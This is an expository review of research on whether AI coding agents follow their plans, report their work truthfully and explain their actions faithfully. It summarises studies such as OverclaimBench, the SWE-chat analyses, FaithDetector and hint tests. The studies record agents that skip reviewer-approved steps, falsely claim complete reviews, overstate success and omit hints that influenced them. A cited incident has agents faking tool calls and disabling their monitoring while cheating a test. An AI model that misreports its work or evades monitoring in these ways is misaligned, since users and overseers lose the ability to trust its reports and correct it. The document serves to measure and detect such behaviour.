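A plan should predict an agent's actions better than the forecasts in the previous section, because the agent writes it for the task at hand and can reread it while working. Over a single step, agents nearly always do what they have just said they will do. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), models played poker and stated each decision, such as "call" or "raise", on a marked line before making the move. The move contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

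The same experiment shows how a crude measurement can make agents look inconsistent. When Wang used a simple program to find the decision in the models' free-text reasoning, the mismatch rose to 26% for Haiku and 22% for Flash-Lite. A model that writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two moves, and the program often picked the wrong one. A coding agent's plan is usually free text too, and the agent has to follow it over dozens of tool calls.

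### Comparing a plan with a log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compare the two in three stages. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first reads what the agent wrote before acting and lists the steps it said it would take. Software then sorts the planned steps and the logged tool calls into the same six types: reading, writing, executing (running commands or tests), network access, orchestration (managing task lists and helper agents) and other. Finally, the software finds the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of types that appears in both records in the same order, ignoring anything in between. If *P* is the plan and *L* the log,

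divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / number of steps in *P*

Suppose the shop's agent writes a five-step plan and then makes five calls. Divergence is 0 if every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, and 1 if none appears.

| | Plan | Log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the table descriptions (read) | Read the table descriptions (read) |
| 2 | Write a script that lists inactive accounts (write) | Read the database settings (read) |
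| 3 | Run the script (execute) | Write the script (write) |
| 4 | Read the list (read) | Run the script (execute) |
| 5 | Run the deletion (execute) | Run the deletion (execute) |

The longest common subsequence is read, write, execute, execute. It has four items, so the divergence is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The missing step is the review of the list.

Six types are too coarse to show whether the agent did what it said. If it had read a help page just before the deletion, instead of reading the settings earlier, the divergence would be 0, even though it never read the list. If it had read the list only after deleting the accounts, the divergence would be 0.2, the same as if it had never read it.

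### Plans in real coding sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich applied this method to SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls. Only 2,646 sessions had both a log and a plan that the model could extract, and these may not be typical of the rest.

The average divergence was 0.36. A separate measure counted the planned types of action that never took place, and by that count agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. The shop's agent would have abandoned none by this count, because its log contains two reads.

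The 27.7% could be wrong in either direction. The median session had six planned steps and 59 tool calls, so an unrelated action of the same type could easily be mistaken for a step the agent skipped. A hand check of 171 extracted steps also found 33 that were not in the agent's text, so the agent may have appeared to abandon steps it never proposed.

It is also unclear what should count as the plan. Some agents keep a task list, usually written early and in terms of the user's request. They also describe their next few steps in prose after reading the code. In the 535 sessions with both, the list and the prose agreed poorly (average F1 of 0.28). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich combined them and would have gotten different results using only one.

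Straying from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). A modest effect is still possible, and developers may leave bad code alone because they haven't noticed it. But this result is no reason to treat a departure from the plan as a sign of poor work.

### Reports that resemble the plan

The agents' final reports referred to about one action in eleven. This is partly unavoidable because the median report made four claims and each claim could match only one action. When a model reconstructed the mix of actions from the report alone, its average F1 was 0.20. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code.

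To test whether reports describe the plan more closely than the work, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated how much of the report's sequence fits inside each. Suppose the shop's agent reports that it read the table descriptions, wrote a script, reviewed the list and deleted the accounts. This gives the sequence read, write, read, execute. All four items appear in that order in the plan, but only three do in the log, so the report is closer to the plan by

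4/4 − 3/4 = 0.25

Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median difference between how closely the report matched the plan and how closely it matched the log was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Adjusting for the length of the three records hardly changed this correlation. When agents followed their plans exactly, their reports were typically closer to the log.

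Some of this pattern might come from how the paper sorts actions into types. In one of its examples, text searches run from the command line count as executing, but a mention of searching in a plan or report would presumably count as reading. The log would then differ from both texts even if all three described the same work, which would increase both the divergence and the report's apparent closeness to the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that the result doesn't establish intent or show that the reports are wrong about outcomes.

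Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each claim in a report, then compared 99 of its verdicts with a human coder's. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the human 36%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the model failed this check, the researchers draw no conclusions about how many claims were false. The one-in-eleven figure also relies partly on this model's matches, but accepting too many matches would make reports look more complete than they are. The extraction of plan steps passed its check, with an F1 of 0.81.

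### Longer plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison that also considers each action's purpose and object. An agent keeps its plan only if every checkable step appears in the log in order, though it may take other actions in between. In one household task, an agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it in the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It had to visit a second countertop to find the mug, but this still counted as keeping the plan.

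The study tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on several sets of tasks. Each agent wrote a plan, which stayed in its prompt while it worked in the usual loop. The table shows the percentage of runs that followed the plan, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. Mind2Web is a set of website tasks.

| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
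| ALFWorld (household) | 22–27 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28–45 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 12–25 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 |

Agents kept more of their plans on WebArena, another set of website tasks, but the paper's text and table give different figures for it.

A decline with plan length is expected, because one missed step counts as failure. An agent with an independent 80% chance of following each step would fully carry out 33% of five-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. The decline in ALFWorld is steeper, but longer plans probably go with harder tasks, and each run had a limit of 24 actions.

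People also find it hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Two annotators who judged 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71 of them, a kappa of 0.35. The automatic check agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, so the percentages in the table are rough.

### Does following the plan help?

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (*From Plan to Action*, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents. The plan came from the harness's instructions, so the researchers could change it and measure the effect. The standard plan for fixing a bug has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

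Liu and colleagues score compliance as the cube root of the product of three numbers. The first is the share of phases the agent carried out, the second is the share in the right order, and the third falls below 1 if the agent added phases of its own. An agent that reproduces the bug before looking through the code, then patches and validates, scores

(1 × 3/4 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.91

One that only finds the code and patches it scores (1/2 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63.

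Successful runs of Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones. Neither DeepSeek-V3 nor GPT-5 mini showed a significant difference, and GPT-5 mini's failed runs were, if anything, more compliant. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so its compliance partly reflected task difficulty.

Removing the plan altogether is a better test of its value, and all four models fixed fewer bugs without it. The drop was far larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-5 mini or Devstral-small, although DeepSeek-R1 had followed the plan least. When the plan left out only the reproduction phase, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently and fixed notably fewer than they did with no plan. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for all four models, although only DeepSeek-V3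 followed the plan more closely. A plan can therefore influence an agent's work even when the agent doesn't follow it step by step.

The plan sometimes caused the failure. Each model had between 4 and 16 bugs that it consistently fixed without the plan and consistently failed to fix with it. In these cases, the plan led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of these fixes came from memory, because the models may have seen the bugs in training.

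*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) also found that agents departed from the plan in successful runs, even when a monitor was steering them back towards it, and describes these departures as productive. But successful runs alone can't show that the departures helped.

Oota and colleagues tested software that enforces an agent's own plan. One version gives the agent each step of a fixed plan in turn. Another lets the agent revise the remaining steps after each result. The table compares agents' success rates under these versions with those of agents that only had the plan in their prompt.

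| Tasks and model | Plan in prompt (%) | Fixed plan enforced (%) | Plan revised after each step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-35B | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemma-4-26B | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 |
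| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6-35B | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 |
| WebArena, Gemma-4-26B | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 |

Enforcing the plan helped in the household tasks (ALFWorld) and coding tasks, but not reliably on websites. In ALFWorld, where the agent doesn't know at the start where objects are, revising the plan worked better than sticking to it, but two of the three models did better with a fixed plan on coding tasks. The versions prompt the models differently, so following the plan may not explain all the gains. The highest success rate, DeepSeek's 91.8% in ALFWorld, came from a version that tried several plans and picked the best result, which an agent working on a live database could not do.

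### What has the reviewer approved?

These results are a reasonable argument for letting agents depart from their plans. An agent writes its plan before it has seen most of the evidence, and some steps turn out to be unnecessary or harmful. But departures are a problem when people use the plan to decide whether to let the agent start. Tools such as Claude Code and Codex have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code and proposes a plan that the developer can correct and accept before the agent changes anything.

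In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) tested whether agents keep the commitments that reviewers add to an agent's plan. Sixteen developers, each working with either Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code or GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, reviewed plans for two new features in a bookmark manager. They reviewed one plan in the agent's ordinary plan mode and the other in Waypoint, a tool that ends each phase of the plan with criteria for checking the work. The agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without human help.

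With ordinary plan mode, the agents kept 11 of the 18 commitments that reviewers had added and the researchers could check. Six of the seven they broke concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. In one case, the accepted plan included a developer's request for a final comparison of the result with every requirement, but the agent never did it. Test results alone would not have revealed the broken commitments, because all 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, including one that left out the planned web and mobile changes.

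With Waypoint, the agents kept 31 of 33 commitments. The criteria may have helped, but Waypoint also changes how the agent plans and carries out the work, and the reviewers' commitments differed between the two conditions. Reviewing and revising took 18 minutes on average with Waypoint, compared with 8 without it. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, although they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan.

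Adaptation is hardest to justify for the kind of step these agents dropped. The manager loses nothing if the shop's agent skips a file search it no longer needs, but skipping the review of the list removes a safeguard that may have been the manager's reason for approving the plan. If the deletion turns out fine anyway, the result won't show that the agent skipped the review.

Reviewers may also approve plans they don't fully understand. Five of the ten software practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed said they had done so, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result later. How sensible a plan looks is also a poor predictor of whether the task will succeed. When Oota and colleagues had a model grade ALFWorld plans, the correlation between the grades and success was at most 0.18.

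Asking the agent to promise to comply adds little. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek models professed a strong commitment to the rules before every run, then broke them under pressure in 2.9 to 6.2% of runs. Because the promise was the same each time, it couldn't help anyone distinguish the runs that followed the rules from those that broke them. Agents sometimes plan to break a commitment rather than doing so in response to events. *When Agents Lie* found that when models in repeated games departed from an announced move, they had usually made a private plan to do so.

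Felder and colleagues describe accepting a plan as permission for a bounded proposal, not a prediction of the code. A manager who accepts "find the accounts with no login for a year, review the list and delete them" has approved a goal and a general method, and allowed the agent to begin. The manager has not approved a particular filter or the loss of customers' orders, because the plan mentions neither. The approval also doesn't guarantee that the review will happen before the deletion, unless the surrounding software enforces that sequence.

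Approving individual actions could fill part of this gap, but developers often do it carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code. The shop's manager would do better to treat the plan as a statement of direction and focus on checking the delete command itself, with the list of accounts in front of them. Felder and colleagues also recommend asking for approval again whenever the scope or assumptions of an accepted plan change.

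## Do agents report truthfully what they did?

When an agent says "I reviewed the list and deleted 412 accounts", the shop's manager can check the statement immediately, because the action log shows whether any call read the list, whereas a promise to review the list before deleting anything can't be checked until the agent has done the job. Reports of past actions should also be the easiest statements for an agent to get right, because they require no prediction and the evidence is usually still in the agent's prompt. If agents often misreport even their past actions, the manager has less reason to rely on what they say they will do next.

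### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents admit to leaving a job unfinished. In their test suite, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews a set of files, writes a one-page brief and says how it scoped the review. There are five tasks:

- auditing the security of a billing service (100 files)
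- reviewing the settings of a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files)
- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- checking a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- planning a software team's next round of work (519 files)

The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a billing service that stores full card numbers. They didn't break any tools or press the agents to claim success, and each set fitted within the proprietary models' prompt limits. Twelve models each attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own harnesses, and the four open models ran in Claude Code.

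Under a lenient rule, a file counted as opened if any tool's output included at least one line that appears in no other file of the set. A search result showing one line of a 200-line file was enough, and so was a line read by a subagent (a helper given part of the work by the main agent). A file name in a directory listing was not enough. An agent could therefore open every file without reading most of the lines, and in 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of them. Skipping lines within an opened file never counted as a false claim.

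When an agent left files unopened, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with a list of those files and judged whether the report disclosed the gap, omitted it, or falsely claimed a full review. The researchers repeated this judgment eight times for each run, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of runs. The judge was therefore consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

The first four numeric columns give percentages of all runs. The last column gives the percentage of incomplete reviews that misled the user, either by a false claim or by omission.

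| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Falsely claimed a full review | Incomplete reviews that misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82 |
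| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96 |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they misled the user. More thorough agents were not necessarily more honest. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol opened every file about as often as Claude Opus 5, but was far less likely to admit it when it had left a file unopened.

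Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run of the proof task, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 files and reported that it had read them all in full. It is more debatable whether a report is misleading when it only fails to mention that files went unread. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. A careful reader might notice that a file can be compiled without being read. 52.8% of the incomplete reviews were misleading if only explicit false claims are counted.

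Users who believed a false claim of full review would often have missed something important. Agents that made such claims failed to report 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. They missed more because they had read less. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their prompt, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read all 221 files and that this was "not a sample", but it had not opened 46 of them, including one that contained the only defect it missed.

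When agents admitted a gap in their review, they missed an even larger share of the defects (76.8%), partly because many of these runs were on the proof task, where defects were hard to find. But their users knew the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest.

Smyth and colleagues also compared runs in which six Claude and GPT models had to use subagents with runs in which they could not. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of these that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The number of misleading reviews still fell, from about 276 to 183. Someone who requires subagents would therefore be misled less often, but when a review was incomplete, the report would be less likely to disclose it.

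These rates don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and deeply nested because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer.

### Complaints from developers

Real coding sessions provide broader but less exact evidence. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions in which developers used Cursor, Claude Code and other coding agents on their own projects. GPT-5.4 found and classified 16,118 episodes of "misalignment", defined as a breakdown that led the developer to object or correct the agent. The researchers checked samples by hand.

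Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the episodes. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common, and one episode could involve several problems. Typically, the agent said that a feature worked or that an upload had succeeded, and the developer replied that this was wrong.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents' reports are false. The data exclude cases where a developer never noticed a false report, or fixed the problem without complaining.

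Misalignment became less frequent per developer message between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of it. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and finished tasks more than honest reports, which are harder to measure. The evidence for this growing share is weaker than it first appears, because inaccurate reports are more common in command-line sessions than in code editors, and command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of session separately, the increase was not statistically significant in either.

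### What false reports get wrong

In November 2026, Yang, He and colleagues examined the disputed statements more closely in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They started from Tang and colleagues' examples in the SWE-chat collection and kept those in which the agent conceded the point after the user challenged it. They then compared each claim with the agent's records and sorted 339 claims into four categories. Some claims fit more than one category, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

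| Problem | Share of claims (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3 | The agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observation | 13.3 | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4 | The agent said a tool prints no closing message in a trial run, and the user produced a trial run that had one. |
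| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3 | The agent reported its fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check concerned an older version. |

Few of these agents had made up their work. In the largest category, they had usually done real work but claimed that it showed more than it did. One agent rebuilt a plug-in and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The plug-in started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should now start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, it hung.

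In another case, users were getting errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said this ensured they would exist. But the routine that code called discarded every block of commands, because each one began with a comment. The log would show that the agent made the edit, but someone had to read the routine to show that the claim was false.

Correcting a claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). These figures include finishing or repairing the work as well as correcting the statement.

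To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues also annotated 435 reports from a random sample of SWE-chat sessions, whether or not a user had complained. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57. They counted claims that go beyond what the records support as unfaithful, so some of the unfaithful claims may have been true.

### Detecting unfaithful claims

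Yang and colleagues used the four categories to build FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report and the log of the work that preceded it, picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the log, and returns a verdict with the evidence. They compared it with a simpler baseline that gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

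On 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, FaithDetector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims and the baseline 59.7%. When FaithDetector raised an alarm, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the baseline. Yang and colleagues summarise this as *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, which gives the rarer unfaithful claims equal weight:

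(88.91 + 97.21) / 2 = 93.06

The baseline scored 80.42. In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. FaithDetector, unlike the baseline, detected that the code used a "Load more" button instead. But FaithDetector could be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent never checked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

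The test left out claims the annotators could not settle, and the annotations may share some of the detector's mistakes. The test still shows that the log alone is often enough to catch a false claim before the user acts on it.

The share of claims judged unfaithful depends heavily on the standard of evidence. The accuracy figures imply that about one in five claims in Yang and colleagues' test was unfaithful. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's human coder accepted only 36% of claims from the same collection of sessions. The two studies used different samples and may also have applied different rules. Yang and colleagues did not reject a claim just because the agent had not tested it.

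### Do agents ever understate their work?

If false reports were ordinary mistakes, some should make the work sound worse than it was. The studies above were unlikely to detect such reports, because OverclaimBench measures only exaggerated coverage and developers have little reason to complain when an agent undersells its work.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of whether agents report their work truthfully. The researchers asked coding agents to build new agents, add features to existing ones, or improve an agent's score on a benchmark. The coding agents ran in Codex on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers compared the coding agents' final reports with their logs, the finished product and the feedback from trial runs. These records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on building new agents and 3 of 19 on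 improving scores.

All nine contradicted reports claimed that the work was complete. If false reports were equally likely to exaggerate or understate the work, the chance that all nine would exaggerate would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. But nine is a small sample, and if nearly all the reports claimed completion, most of the false ones would too.

Some of the agents they produced also made false claims. In 13 of the 33 runs that added features to an existing agent and delivered a result, the modified agent reported outcomes that its records contradicted. One agent for writing software documentation left four of the five required kinds of output empty in every test but reported that the job was complete.

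A report can also be accurate and still give a false impression. Eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases that their builders could see, but averaged 9.9 on unseen cases. A builder that reported the high score would have been telling the truth, and a reader who checked the report against the builder's log would not have discovered the low scores on unseen cases.

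### What the developers report

AI companies now measure some of this themselves and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. They also quote Anthropic as acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A false report from a subagent could then reach the user as the main agent's own finding.

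Claude Fable 5's rate of dishonest summaries in a coding test was 4.6%, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to a summary of the Fable 5 card by the agency Digital Applied (2026). Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of its OverclaimBench runs. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things, but a low rate in one kind of work does not guarantee a low rate in another. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with a newer version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

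### Error, omission and deception

Suppose the shop's agent read 300 of the 412 accounts before deleting them all, and then reported, "I reviewed all 412." This could be an error if the harness had condensed the agent's history into a summary that wrongly listed the review as finished, or if a subagent had wrongly reported that it was. It would be deception if the agent had registered that 112 accounts were unread and made the claim so that the manager would believe the review was complete. If the agent had instead written, "I reviewed accounts and deleted 412," that would be an omission, because the report is true but the manager would probably assume the agent had read them all.

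The log shows that the first statement is false and the second incomplete, but not what caused the agent to make either one. Smyth and colleagues therefore define an overclaim without reference to intent. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 48.17% of their cases of inaccurate self-reporting.

Some false reports look like genuine mistakes. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to approve, it sometimes restated the flawed step in its correct form, then said it had checked the argument line by line. It may have recalled the familiar version of the proof instead of checking the one in the file. The agent that tested its plug-in with a stand-in also seems to have drawn an unjustified conclusion from a real result. A claim to have read 240 files after opening one is harder to explain as a mistake.

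Training could produce such claims without any plan to deceive. If graders see only the report, a model earns the same reward for convincingly claiming to have finished as for finishing, and claiming takes less effort when the work is long. Smyth and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it. They note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to a similar cause, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models, 93.6% were still misleading.

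Evidence of deliberate concealment is stronger in a few unusual cases. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that an agent had wrongly denied making a change and that the company had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

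Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card covering Claude Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. It did find the model less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more willing to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false. These findings don't explain why agents overclaim without being told to.

The admissions that Yang and colleagues collected don't establish whether the agents had the facts when they made false reports, either. Some agents conceded only after checking their work again, and a model may also concede because the user insists. A more informative test would be to ask an agent which files it had opened, immediately after its report and without suggesting that anything is wrong. If an agent that had falsely claimed to have read every file correctly listed the ones it had opened, missing information would not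 explain the false claim.

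## Do an agent's stated reasons explain its actions?

The action log can show that the shop's agent deleted 412 accounts without reading the list, but not why. If the manager asks, the agent might answer, "I skipped the review because there was a backup." This explanation is *plausible* if it makes sense to someone who knows the situation, but it is *faithful* only if the backup influenced the decision. The manager could test this by running the agent several times on a copy of the system that has no backup. If it skips the review just as often, the backup probably made no difference.

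The manager could also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before it acted. Like a written plan, this text can affect the next tool call, whereas an explanation requested afterwards comes too late to do so. The PocketOS agent admitted only after deleting the database that it had guessed. A model could write an account that fits the events this well from the log alone.

Reasoning written in advance can be unfaithful too, because a model's action may already be determined before it writes anything, and the model then produces an argument for that action. Researchers mainly test how faithful an explanation is in two ways. They introduce a known cause of the action and see whether the explanation mentions it, or they check whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

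### Hints that go unmentioned

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model gives that answer only when the hint is there, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) was an influential early test of whether models' stated reasons explain their answers. The prompts, given to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, hinted at an answer, either by making "A" the correct answer to every worked example or by having the user suggest one. Hints towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the hints.

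Those models reasoned step by step because the prompt asked them to. Developers train newer *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before every answer, which might have made them more open about their reasons. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of the same question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also acknowledged them less than half the time.

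*Lie to Me* compares what newer models write in their reasoning with what they write in their answers. The two differed greatly for three of the models.

| Model | Mentioned the hint in its reasoning (%) | Mentioned the hint in its answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8 | 5.3 |

Someone who read only these models' answers would almost never learn about the hint. An answer that omits it isn't necessarily false, since short answers leave out most of the reasoning. But users often see only the answer, and some developers don't give outsiders access to the full chain of thought.

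These percentages also depend on how researchers decide what counts as mentioning a hint. Across all the models in *Lie to Me*, 69.7% of the reasoning was rated faithful when Claude Sonnet was the judge, and 82.6% when text matching was combined with a different model. The two methods differed by 43 points on hints in which the user expresses an opinion. The studies also used different questions and hints, so the higher rates in 2026 don't show that models have become more honest since 2025.

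In every model family, models were less likely to acknowledge a hint that involved social pressure, such as a user's opinion, than one that involved breaking the rules. If the shop's agent deleted the accounts because the manager seemed impatient, it might therefore be less likely to mention that reason.

Hint tests may also become less useful as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that the tests work only when a model makes a particular kind of mistake. If a stronger model ignores the hint, its explanation has no use of the hint to disclose, but its other explanations may still be unfaithful. The paper quotes Anthropic's model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

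### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

The second test works even when the model makes no mistake. If the shop's agent skipped the review because there was a backup, someone who knows that reason should be better at predicting what the agent will do when there is no backup.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies this idea to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. In one set of cases, a model reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. Another model, the observer, then predicts what the first will decide about a second patient, whose profile differs in at most two features. The observer makes one prediction knowing only the first decision and another after reading the explanation. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

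(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

For every model, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, explanations reduced observers' errors, by 11 to 37%. The observers' accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they gave observers the model's chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user.

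However, 5 to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The rate was about 7% for the leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, again sparing the women.

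The study found little sign that models were generally concealing social bias, although that example suggests a hidden preference. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people had different levels of education. A difference in sex, race or age had almost no effect. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they weighed the facts that mattered most.

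Karvonen and colleagues found in August 2026 that explanations by Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B of their own behaviour did not help observers predict how they would respond to altered prompts. The observers were five models ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. They made their predictions from a transcript of the model's behaviour, with or without its explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific statements about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong. A strong observer could apparently do better by relying on its own reading of the transcript.

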